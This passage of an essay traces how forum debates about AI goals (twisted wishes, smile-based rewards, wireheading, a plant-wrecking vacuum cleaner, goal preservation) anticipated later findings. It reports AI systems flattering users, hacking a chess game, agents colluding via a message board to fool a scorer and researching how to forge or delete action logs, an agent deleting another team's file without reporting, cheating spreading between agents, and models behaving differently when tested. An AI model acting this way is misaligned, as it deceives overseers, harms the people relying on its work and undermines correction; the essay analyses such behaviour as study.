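The order of the answers also affects voting. *The myopia of crowds*, a 2017 analysis of 250 Stack Exchange communities, found that voters rely on shortcuts, such as an answer's place in the list, instead of weighing every answer. These shortcuts explained more of the voting when a question had more answers, and this one had 27. In an experiment, Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman found the same preference for answers near the top, and the preference grew when an answer looked popular (*Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, 2018). *Counterfactual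 Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting* (2025) cites earlier research on online reviews, in which early posts got more votes because more people saw them, and their lead then kept them ahead.

Position alone could have produced the gap between "get the goals right beforehand" and "raise it well". Suppose two equally good answers stand one above the other, and everyone who reads an answer is equally likely to vote for it. If half the readers stop after the upper answer, the lower one will get half as many votes. The actual ratio was 45 to 86, or 0.52. The effect of position would have to be much stronger to explain a score of 3.

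The total also combines votes cast over ten years. Voters in 2014 were judging a proposal about an imaginary program, but by 2024 a voter had probably used a chatbot. Some voters weren't regular users of the site. A post on LessWrong linked to the thread and urged people to "go insert some rationality into the discussion", so some of the votes for views popular on LessWrong may have come from its readers.

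The voting may favour pessimism because of who uses the site. Worldbuilding Stack Exchange's *What topics can I ask about here?* describes a site for "designers, writers, artists, gamers and enthusiasts" who want help with imaginary worlds, and a machine that nobody can control is more useful to a novelist than one that works. A single thread is not enough to tell how large any of these effects was.

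### Raising a machine like a child

The second-placed proposal is a way to meet the deadline set by the first. Parents can't write down everything a child should want, and they know that the child will one day be stronger than they are and perhaps cleverer. So they start while the child is weak. They praise some things and forbid others, explain their reasons, set an example, and allow more freedom as the child earns their trust. By the time they can no longer enforce anything, they usually don't need to, because the child has come to want much of what they hoped. If the same process worked on a machine, its makers could safely lose control of it.

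The idea has advantages over the wishes and laws. Nobody has to define harm, since the learner works out the meaning from thousands of cases. Teachers can see mistakes and correct them while they are still small. The method also has a long record of success with humans.

The reply was that children inherit dispositions that a machine lacks. Babies grow attached to the people who look after them, and young children copy others, want approval and are often upset when someone else cries. Praise and scolding work because the child already cares about approval. Upbringing alone isn't enough, since a cat raised by the same loving people doesn't learn to keep promises.

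Good behaviour during the upbringing wouldn't reveal the difference, as an invented example shows. A child and a machine are both learning to share a toy, and each loses 2 points of enjoyment by sharing. The child cares about its friend's pleasure and a parent's approval, while the machine cares only about approval.

| | Friend's pleasure | Parent's approval | Cost of sharing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
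| Child, parent watching | 3 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Machine, parent watching | 0 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Child, parent away | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Machine, parent away | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

While the parent watches, both learners gain 4 points by sharing. When the parent leaves, the child still shares but the machine stops sharing. A parent could test for this by pretending to leave, which might work on a simple machine. But a machine clever enough to suspect a test would keep sharing until it was sure nobody could see.

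A defender of the upbringing idea could answer that the makers should build in the missing dispositions. Hibbard had planned something like this when he compared his machine to a baby. But somebody would have to specify those dispositions, which is again the problem of specifying goals. The defender must be hoping that a newborn's dispositions are easier to specify than an adult's values. There is some reason to hope so, because whatever a child inherits through its genes has to fit into the human genome, which holds about six billion bits, most of them unrelated to kindness. But nobody knows how to identify the bits that are related to kindness, or how to translate them for a machine that has no body and no childhood.

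The reply goes too far if it means that a machine can have no moral ideas before its upbringing begins. A language model picks up ideas of fairness and honesty from human writing before its trainers start to correct it. This leaves open whether those ideas guide what the model does when nobody is checking, which is the same question as whether the machine in the table cares about its friend.

The analogy with raising children has another weakness, which would remain even if machines inherited everything children do. Upbringing sometimes fails, but societies survive because each badly raised adult has about as much power as anyone else. If upbringing works 99 times in 100, a town of 10,000 adults has 9,900 people to restrain the 100 who turn out badly. If a single machine were more powerful than everybody together, the same success rate would mean a one per cent chance that it turns out badly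 and nobody can restrain it.

### Lessons and weights

Teaching a machine ethics as part of raising it may not make it ethical, just as a student can pass an ethics course without becoming a better person. Legg and Yudkowsky had reached this point in 2008, when Legg said that his machine would understand human morality but might not adopt it as a goal. The answer that scored 14 needs something to turn the lessons into motives, as inherited dispositions do for a child.

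Hard-coded weights do supply a motive. The machine has several wants, each with a number for its importance, and it adds them up to compare plans. If x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on are the amounts of each thing it wants, and w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and so on are the weights, the total is:

U = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …

Suppose a machine that runs a car factory gains 1 point for every car and loses 1,000 points for every injured worker. It will accept an injury whenever this allows it to build more than 1,000 extra cars. If the penalty is raised to a million points, it will still accept an injury for more than a million extra cars, and a machine with enough factories can build that many. If the penalty is infinite, no number of cars can justify the slightest risk of an injury, so the factory shuts down. Strict priority would have paralyzed Asimov's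 robots in the same way.

People do make trade-offs like this, for instance when a government sets a speed limit, and writing the weights down at least lets others argue about them. But weights are dangerous in a very powerful machine because their author chose them with ordinary quantities in mind. A penalty that looks enormous in one factory can be trivial across a planet. The author also has to think of every want that matters, because anything missing from the sum has a weight of zero.

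### The vacuum cleaner and the house plants

Some of the most precise thinking in the thread was in the comments. One commenter described a vacuum cleaner that knocks over house plants to collect more dirt. The vacuum needs neither superintelligence nor malice to do this, and its goal sounds like one a sensible engineer might choose. The figures here are invented and describe a room with 50 grams of dust on the floor and three plants, each in 500 grams of soil.

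| Plan | Dirt collected | Dirt left on the floor | Plants still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 g | 50 g | 3 |
| Clean the floor | 50 g | 0 g | 3 |
| Knock over the plants, then clean up | 1,550 g | 0 g | 0 |

A machine designed to collect as much dirt as possible will knock over plants to get at their soil. In a room without plants, the amount of dirt collected is a good measure of cleaning, so a test there would not reveal the problem. Experimenters had already seen something similar in hardware, when a circuit they were evolving to produce a regular signal became a radio that picked up a regular one from nearby equipment.

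The obvious fix is to score the machine on the dirt left on the floor. Knocking over the plants then no longer improves its score, because the last two plans both leave a clean floor. But the measure still leaves out the plants, so the machine loses no points for knocking them over. If a pot stands in front of a dusty corner, the machine will push it over and vacuum up the soil. Keeping the dog out of the room would also now improve its score.

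The vacuum cleaner example makes a smaller point than the paperclip maximizer does, which is that a measure can stop tracking what people want as soon as the machine finds a new way to raise it. Discussion of the paperclip maximizer often stopped at the objection that a clever machine would know what its owner meant, or would find its goal silly. That objection doesn't apply here, because nobody can claim that a vacuum cleaner is that clever.

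Another comment proposed that the machine should learn its goal from feedback. One way to do this is to leave the machine unsure of what its owner wants and have it treat the owner's reactions as evidence. Suppose the vacuum cleaner thinks it equally likely that it should collect as much dirt as possible or that it should keep the room as the owner likes it. It knocks over a plant, and the owner shouts. If shouting has a 90 per cent chance when the owner cares about the room and a 10 per cent chance when only dirt matters, the machine should now believe that the owner cares about the room with a probability of:

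(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A second plant and a second shout would raise this to nearly 99 per cent. Nobody had to mention plants in the instructions.

This looks like an alternative to the top answer because the machine keeps learning its goal after it is switched on, but its makers still have to decide beforehand how it treats a complaint. A machine that treats shouting as evidence of what the owner wants will leave the plants alone even when the owner is out, while one that treats shouting as a penalty to avoid will wait until the owner has gone to work and then knock the plants over. Both would behave well with the owner in the room, like the child and the machine with the toy.

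A vacuum cleaner that learns from complaints will also ruin at least one plant before anyone corrects it. That loss is acceptable, but an owner killed by a machine's first mistake can't correct the machine. Feedback suits small, reversible errors, and the person who started the thread was worried about severe, irreversible ones.

A commenter called trichoplax remarked, perhaps as a joke, "This sounds like a job for a powerful AI." Someone on the site later took the remark seriously, because such a machine might need more supervision than humans could provide. An AI supervisor could watch more closely than a person, but it would also need a goal. Using one therefore helps only if its goal is easier to get right, for example because the supervisor is weaker or has a narrower task.

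### Users notice the convention

People who posted later questions on the site assumed that readers already expected the AI's goal to fail. One question was titled *AI tasked with bringing down medical costs? What could possibly go wrong?* If a health service spends $10,000 a year on each of a million patients, an AI with this goal could halve the bill by finding treatments at half the price or by letting half of the patients die.

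The person who asked *What directive would cause an ASI to put everyone in a benevolent Matrix?* started with a disaster and wanted a goal that would cause it. In the scenario, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) misinterprets "a simple good-intentions directive" and moves all of humanity into a simulation, like the one in the film *The Matrix*, without anyone noticing. The simulation had to be as ordinary as real life. The asker saw that the goal therefore had to be something unrelated to happiness, since a machine trying to make people happy would have improved the simulation.

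A surviving copy contains only one answer, which uses Asimov's laws. The machine learns from the world's telescopes that an asteroid will strike in 20 years and calculates that human technology won't be able to stop it. The First Law forbids it to let humans come to harm through inaction. It decides that losing a body is not an injury as long as a copy of the mind survives, so it uploads everyone. It leaves out people's memories of the upload so that nobody suffers from knowing. Afterwards, no humans remain to give it orders, including an order to reverse the upload.

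The plot is ingenious but inconsistent. The machine has to count the uploaded people as human under the First Law, or it would have failed to save anyone, but not under the Second Law, or they could order it to put them back. A writer who starts with the simulation as the ending can easily miss that the machine's rules don't lead there.

*Do we fall into an "artificial intelligence" trope or is it reality?*, a later question, links to both the 2014 thread and the medical-costs question. The user who posted it had noticed that whenever anyone on the site gave an AI a goal, there seemed to be "no preventing it from going absolutely wrong in the worst possible way". The user suggested that this might be only a convention from Asimov and other stories, and asked whether, if the pattern was so dependable, people could program an AI to be evil and count on it to turn out good.

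The joke helps separate two claims that the site's users had run together. One is that a machine will probably miss the goal its makers intended, and the other is that it will do the opposite. If a machine is equally likely to end up with any of 1,000 goals, and only one of them is good, its makers have one chance in 1,000 of getting the good goal even if they ask for its exact opposite, so asking for evil doesn't help. The vacuum cleaner isn't trying to harm plants or make the room dirty. Exact reversal needs a special cause, such as the misplaced minus sign that worried a programmer on Slashdot in 2004. Reversal appeals mainly to storytellers, because a machine that starts killing the people it was built to protect makes a neater plot than one that fills a warehouse with soil.

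The author also asked whether robots that maximize human happiness could realistically work as intended, and said that the definition of happiness would "have to be handwaved", or assumed without explanation. That assumption skips the hardest part of the problem. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued for years over what such a machine would count as happiness and whether its makers could get that right. If a story assumes a correct definition and a machine that follows it, the robots could realistically work as intended.

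## Which forum ideas foresaw later technical findings

A forum post can be said to have foreseen a later finding if it meets three conditions: (1) it named a mechanism, meaning the steps by which a goal would produce the bad result; (2) its claim was specific enough to turn out wrong; and (3) it appeared before researchers had shown the same thing. This test excludes loose resemblances between old posts and recent news, which are easy to find. For example, "Superintelligence will be dangerous" fails the first two conditions, while "A machine rewarded for smiles will look for easier ways to get them than making people happy" meets both and counts if it was posted before researchers had shown the same thing.

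The table applies the test to five ideas. Each idea, at least in its best version, included a mechanism, so the verdicts depend mostly on what researchers already knew.

| Forum idea | Later finding | What researchers already had | Case from 2025 or 2026 | Foresight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted wishes (2007) | Specification gaming | A warning in 1960, examples by 1994 | A model hacked its chess game in 88% of runs | No |
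| Smiles as reward (2003) | Flattery from models trained on approval | The general principle | A company withdrew a flattering update within days | Mostly |
| Faking one's own inputs (2003) | Wireheading | An example from the early 1980s | About 1,200 agents shared a message board used to plan ways of fooling a scorer | No |
| The vacuum cleaner and the plants (2014) | Harmful side effects | The warning of 1960 | An agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using | No |
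| Protecting present goals (2002) | Resistance to retraining | No demonstration | The cheating cases don't test it | Undecided |

### Twisted wishes and specification gaming

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, had the central idea of the wish debates almost fifty years earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he warned about machines that do what people ask for rather than what they mean. He gave the example of a factory owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also wrote that a machine learning to fight a nuclear war would have to practise on a war game, since enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine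 may choose a strategy that wins on points but destroys the country.

Wiener illustrated the danger with the sorcerer's apprentice, "The Monkey's Paw" and the genie of the *Arabian Nights*. He called the magic in such tales literal-minded, although his genie has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees it, so the posters distinguished literal from malicious genies more sharply than he did. He also worried more about speed than about intelligence, because a fast machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. He wrote that its makers had better be sure they have given it the purpose they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". A LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, points out how much of this overlaps with Yudkowsky's essay on wishes.

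Wiener himself passes the test, because he predicted this kind of failure before anyone had built a machine that failed this way. By the time of the forum games, researchers had examples. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 cases from the work of more than 50 researchers who used simulated evolution. In this method, a computer makes random changes to a design, scores each version with a formula called a fitness function, and breeds from the best. In 1994, Karl Sims scored virtual creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping they would evolve the ability to walk. Instead, they became tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to travel farther.

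The same thing happened in hardware. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal of its own. The circuit had ten transistors, and the target was 25,000 cycles a second. Transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate, so a score for oscillation alone would have given evolution nothing to start from. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output as well, even noise. Above 60 cycles a second, the score was:

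F = a + k × (f<sub>min</sub> / f<sub>max</sub>) × (f<sub>target</sub> − |f<sub>target</sub> − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f<sub>min</sub> and f<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest of 20 readings, and k is a constant. The fraction equals 1 when the signal is perfectly steady, and the last bracket is largest when the signal matches the target. The formula does not distinguish between a signal the circuit makes and one it picks up.

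Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. But Bird and Layzell found that some high-scoring circuits were using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, instead of oscillating stably. Those signals held steady for the two milliseconds each measurement took, long enough for a good score. Some of the real oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

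Programmers could have read about this at the time. In September 2002, Cunliffe forwarded a *New Scientist* report of the experiment to a Python education list (*Radio emerges from the electronic soup*), but nobody replied.

The forums' best contribution was to explain why fixing failures one at a time eventually stops working, rather than to discover specification gaming itself. The research evidence for that explanation is mixed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software. When used to fix a sorting program, GenProg made it return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In the GenProg cases, researchers eventually got good repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour. Patching was less successful in a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon,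 which first put every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration. Patching works best when people can look at each failure and try again, and Yudkowsky had assumed a device so powerful that they wouldn't be able to.

The modern version uses language models instead of evolution or a genie. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, summarises an experiment in which Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won normally, but it hacked the game in 88 per cent of its runs by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 per cent of 123 runs. Both models are old now, but newer ones still cheat, some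 often.

### Smiles as reward and training on approval

Hibbard's 2001 plan to reward a machine through a trained recogniser of happiness resembles current practice more closely than anything else in the archives. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT by starting with a model that has already learned from text and training it on examples of good answers. Developers then have the model answer prompts, rate the answers with several reward signals, and adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings depend partly on whether users like the answers.

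Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness would produce the signs without the happiness, and that it would appear to work as long as it was weak. Something like his first prediction came true in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the updated model flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions and fed their anger and doubts.

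OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some invented scores show how training can favour flattery without anyone wanting it to. Suppose an honest answer earns 8 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one earns 4 and 9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 5. If its share falls to 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.2.

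The update also passed inspection, as Yudkowsky's machine would have. OpenAI's behavioural tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company trusted the users' reaction. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on Monday.

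This is the clearest success in the archives, with two qualifications. The update passed because the people judging it enjoyed the flattery, not because a weak machine was waiting to become strong. Hibbard also deserves some of the credit. He had argued that a machine should learn what makes people happy in the long run, and a broader reward signal did limit flattery until OpenAI weakened that signal.

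Yudkowsky also made a much stronger claim. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) preserves an exchange in which he called Hibbard's reinforcement architecture "invariably fatal" and said he would prohibit it if he were in the habit of proposing regulations. Companies have since trained many models partly on human approval without any such disaster. This doesn't refute him, because he had said that the machine would seem harmless until it could win, but that condition also makes this part of his prediction impossible to test on weaker machines.

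Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from November 2026, still flatters users after the update. Gray Swan, a security company that publishes safety tests of AI models, gives it a sycophancy score of 17.0 per cent in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

### Faked inputs and wireheading

With the microscopic mannequins in the same exchange, a machine would also be faking its own inputs. It would leave its reward system alone and show the recogniser something that scored higher than real people. This is one form of wireheading. Another is to interfere with the scoring directly, which a program had done about twenty years earlier.

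Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, from the early 1980s, searched for useful rules of thumb and scored each one by its worth. One rule's score quickly rose almost to the maximum of 999. Lenat eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Forum members came to know the story through LessWrong's wiki, which compares such rules to viruses. Something similar happened with GenProg, which scored programs by how closely their output matched a set of target files. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how one candidate deleted those files, after which the test gave perfect marks to that candidate and all its competitors.

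In July 2026 the same kind of behaviour appeared on a much larger scale. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a message board. Agents used it to organise several large projects for fooling or tampering with the test's automated scorer. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scorer worked. Agents also researched how to forge or delete records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check those records.

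METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the other agents. The older debates had no parallel to this. The wireheading machine discussed on the mailing lists worked alone and pursued its own reward.

### The vacuum cleaner and side effects

The Worldbuilding commenter's vacuum cleaner, which knocks over house plants to collect more dirt, combines two failures. Collecting the extra dirt is specification gaming of the kind Sims had observed in 1994. The ruined plants are a loss that the score leaves out. Wiener had already described such a loss with his war machine, which wins its points while sacrificing everything else the country values. The comment therefore fails the third condition, but it is still one of the best illustrations posted because it concerns an ordinary job.

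The failure now turns up in ordinary jobs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case from Gray Swan's tests in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The free space corresponds to the dirt in the vacuum cleaner example, and the deleted file corresponds to the plants. The vacuum cleaner's owner would see the soil on the carpet after coming home, but the other team may not find out about the deletion until it needs the file.

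Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which 622, or 17.2 per cent, involve destructive actions. Nobody has verified the complaints, and a language model sorted them into categories. People are also more likely to post about a deleted file than about a session where nothing went wrong, so the figure doesn't show how often agents destroy things.

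### Protected goals and resistance to retraining

Yudkowsky's argument that a machine would keep its own goals from changing is the most ambitious of the five. It has a clear mechanism and a definite result, and nobody had demonstrated anything like it in 2002.

Yudkowsky and Hibbard both seem to have been wrong about where the reward would be. Yudkowsky imagined a module inside the machine, which the machine could delete. Hibbard (2002), in *FAI and SSSM*, answered that reinforcement learning is fundamental to how brains work, not an optional part. In the procedure OpenAI describes, developers apply rewards from outside the model and then adjust it. A model acting to preserve its goals would therefore have little to delete, and would have to get good ratings during training while hiding what it would otherwise do, or persuade people not to retrain it.

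The cheating cases don't show this, because an agent that fools a scorer may not care whether its goals later change. In a proper test, the testers would tell a model that training is about to replace one of its goals. They would then compare its behavior when it believes training is under way with its behavior when it believes nobody will use its answers, and check whether the old goal survives.

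Even a positive result would need careful reading. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how a researcher named Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever a mutation appeared, he measured the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction sped up anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop reproducing when they met them. After Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, the organisms sometimes skipped the tasks that made them reproduce faster. One that skipped them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking whole family lines.

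These organisms resisted correction about as well as Yudkowsky's machine would have, even though they had no goals to protect. Selection kept the ones that happened to look slow when they were tested. Training a model also selects among behaviours, so a model that acts differently when tested might have a plan, or only a habit that the tests never penalised.

### What posters missed

Most posters expected someone to write an AI's goal directly into its code. Hibbard was the main exception. Wiener had been another, and his 1960 article was ahead of many posters of the 2000s in this respect. It described draughts programs that reviewed their past games and adjusted the weight they gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the people who had programmed them.

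The Worldbuilding answer that proposed hard-coded weights was closer to the truth than it seemed. OpenAI says that the choice of reward signals and "their relative weighting" shapes how a model behaves. But these weights apply to the signals used in training rather than to the model's goals, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do. The sycophantic update showed this, since each of its changes had looked beneficial to developers individually.

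Few posters expected machines to learn human concepts from text before they could do much in the world. This mistake mattered most in the dispute over whether a clever machine would know what people meant, and it also led posters to put a great deal of effort into definitions. A better definition of "win" would hardly have helped o3, since a model trained on so much human writing has read plenty about what counts as a fair game of chess. Hibbard's reply that the proposed ban on reinforcement learning would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence" also looks weak now, because language models acquire much of their ability from text before any reinforcement learning begins.

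Posters also did not expect failures to be partial and frequent, or to vary as widely between models as they now do. They usually imagined a goal that was either right or fatally wrong, in a machine so powerful that no one could correct it after its first serious failure. For 20 models, Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the results run from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1 per cent, with a range from 1.2 to 7.8. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

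If even the lowest of these rates held in ordinary use, a company giving its agents 10,000 tasks a day would get about 80 cheats a day. Real rates may be higher than measured where the cheating is subtle. The UK AI Security Institute treats the counts of cheating in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that reads the agents' records may miss cases. Nobody had prompted the models in those tests to cheat.

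Reward Hacking in the Wild rates the harm in about 79 per cent of its complaints as negligible or minor and in 3.4 per cent as severe. Such figures were of little use in a forum debate about the fate of the galaxy. The closest equivalent in the older discussions came from the former robotics employee on Slashdot, who ranked bugs by severity.

Classifying goals as simply right or wrong also can't account for an agent whose behaviour depends on what it has just seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, using six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before seeing anything from a teammate. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent did so after seeing a teammate get away with it, and 34 per cent still cheated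 after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt.

The habit also carried over to new problems. Vaid gave agents one with no record of earlier work, and 70 per cent of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Posters had argued for years about how one machine might corrupt its own goal, but they gave little thought to machines picking up bad habits from each other.

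Small failures may still be related to the large ones that worried forum posters. Faisal mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If that result is general, the posters were wrong about how large failures would begin but might still be right that they could happen.

### Among thousands of posts, some had to be right

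The objection that some predictions would come true by luck is serious. If posters made 2,000 specific predictions and each had one chance in 500 of coming true by luck, about four would come true, and the chance of at least one would be 98 per cent. Somebody looking back from 2026 could cite only those four as evidence that the forums had foresight.

The test solves part of the problem, because a lucky guess may get the result right but seldom gets the steps right as well. The third condition eliminated three of the five ideas, all of them famous or memorable. But the test doesn't count the misses. Anyone who pairs posts with findings today starts with the findings and looks for posts that match. A fairer method would be to list every specific claim in some complete months of SL4 before checking any of them, then score the whole list. Nobody can do that for the forums as a whole, because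 so much of the early record is lost.

Luck is a less plausible explanation for the argument over smiles than for a stray remark, because Hibbard and Yudkowsky defended their positions for years, answered objections and revised what they had said. But they also made opposite predictions, so one of them was likely to look right later. Yudkowsky therefore deserves credit mainly for his reasoning that a learner will pursue the sign of approval even when it no longer matches what it was supposed to measure. OpenAI gave a similar explanation of its update. Yudkowsky's record on other questions was mixed, especially on how soon machines would master language.

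Hindsight makes the old warnings look both more obvious and more precise than they were. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* notes that people overestimate how predictable a result was once they know it. Knowing the result also lets them read specific meaning into a vague warning. Someone who read the mannequin email in 2003 and believed it would have expected the human race to end, and would hardly have recognised the email's warning in a chatbot that flattered people for a few days in April.

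## How forum ideas reached researchers and the public

A forum post can turn out to be right without having influenced anyone. A researcher who tells the story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas may never have read a forum, since Wiener had used the first two in print by 1960 and the Midas story is thousands of years old. Evidence of influence is stronger when a forum poster later went into research or is cited in a book.

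### From the lists to the laboratories

As a student in London in the 1990s, Bostrom posted occasionally to the Extropians list. He later remembered a few interesting ideas there among "large quantities of silly, mistaken, or outright offensive stuff", and said his own posts fell into all of those categories. He would have preferred the messages to stay buried, but he accepted that people had since developed the good ideas elsewhere and written them up more readably. Muehlhauser similarly wrote in his timeline that Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Goertzel and others developed ideas from the list in their public writing. Muehlhauser ran Yudkowsky's institute and had an interest in saying so, but Bostrom did not. Bostrom was still in contact with these circles in October 2004, when a member of SL4 answered a message of his.

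Shane Legg, who argued with Yudkowsky about happy faces on Overcoming Bias in 2008, later founded a laboratory. On Halloween 2009 he spoke about superintelligence to 50 people at a meeting of UKH+, a British transhumanist group. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that the last of Legg's 43 slides described a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. The same year, Legg criticized Yudkowsky's institute for relying entirely on one centrally coordinated, provably correct design. He thought it should back several promising teams, more like a venture-capital company.

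Legg then co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, according to Edge's *Shane Legg*. He kept in touch with the forums, and Wikipedia's *Shane Legg* cites a questionnaire on AI risk that he answered for LessWrong in June 2011. He was already a machine-intelligence researcher when he joined the 2008 argument, so the forums did not make him one. He argued with people there and rejected the forums' best-known plan.

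### *Superintelligence* and the textbook

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took these arguments to a much larger audience. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who had debated Hibbard's design, wrote that Yudkowsky had already put forward every big idea in Bostrom's book in mailing-list messages, blog posts and essays. He thought Bostrom's contribution was to argue for them with the care of a good analytic philosopher. Goertzel admitted that this was a slight oversimplification and unfair to Bostrom, who had added many detailed ideas of his own.

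Goertzel seems to have given Yudkowsky too much of the credit, judging by the Extropians archive. In December 1998, Bostrom told Yudkowsky that a superintelligent machine might not be moral. In the same thread, Bostrom argued that the 150,000 people who die every day must be weighed against everyone who might ever live, and he published a paper on that theme five years later. Other parts of the book probably come from Yudkowsky. One reader found that the chapter on how quickly an AI might improve itself shares many terms and arguments with Yudkowsky's posts in a debate on the subject.

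LessWrong members also knew about *Superintelligence* well before it appeared. Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline already used Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation", meaning that a machine achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. He applied it to the robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands". A commenter on the timeline recalled attending a workshop on the book in 2011. *Superintelligence* is therefore the clearest case of influence on a major book, though the influence ran in both directions. Bostrom already knew the forum arguments because he had taken part in them.

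The leading AI textbook had mentioned Yudkowsky even earlier. The 2010 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes Friendly AI in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*. It says that designers should build in friendliness from the start but expect their designs to have flaws and the robot to change as it learns, so they need "a mechanism for evolving AI systems under a system of checks and balances". The passage cites Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter rather than a forum. But Hibbard had attacked a draft of that chapter by email in 2006, so the argument had already faced the kind of criticism the mailing lists offered.

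The phrase "checks and balances" is a little surprising because in the 1990s Yudkowsky had argued against controlling an AI with layers of enforcement and wanted a machine that would not need them. The textbook gave his project a respectable place in the field, but students who read only that passage would have missed much of the disagreement behind it.

### King Midas and the off switch

Russell later became one of the best-known researchers to warn about badly chosen goals, and he usually explained the danger with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. In *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), he describes a robot that pursues the wrong objective brilliantly and destroys humanity. He proposes that the robot instead learn what people want by watching them. It would treat a request as evidence of what they want, so it could have warned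 Midas that his food and his relatives would turn to gold too.

In 2020, Quanta Magazine published Russell's account of how he reached this view. On the Paris metro in 2014, listening to a choral piece he had to learn for a rehearsal, he decided that the purpose of AI was to improve the overall quality of human experience. He didn't know how a machine could tell what would improve it. A few months later, he discussed *inverse reinforcement learning* with Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry, and there he connected this method to that goal. Russell had developed the method in 1998. A program using it watches somebody's actions and works out what reward that person is after.

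Russell took his image from a myth and his method from his own research, and no forum appears in either account. But he didn't reach his ideas entirely independently. He combined the two while talking to a former Extropian, and the textbook he wrote with Norvig had cited Yudkowsky four years earlier, although Norvig may have written that passage.

Russell's group also worked on a problem older than the forums. In 1970 I. J. Good pointed out that people might not be able to switch off a very intelligent machine. For its operators, it could recommend older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and it could later replace them with robots. Russell's group asked when a machine would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone.

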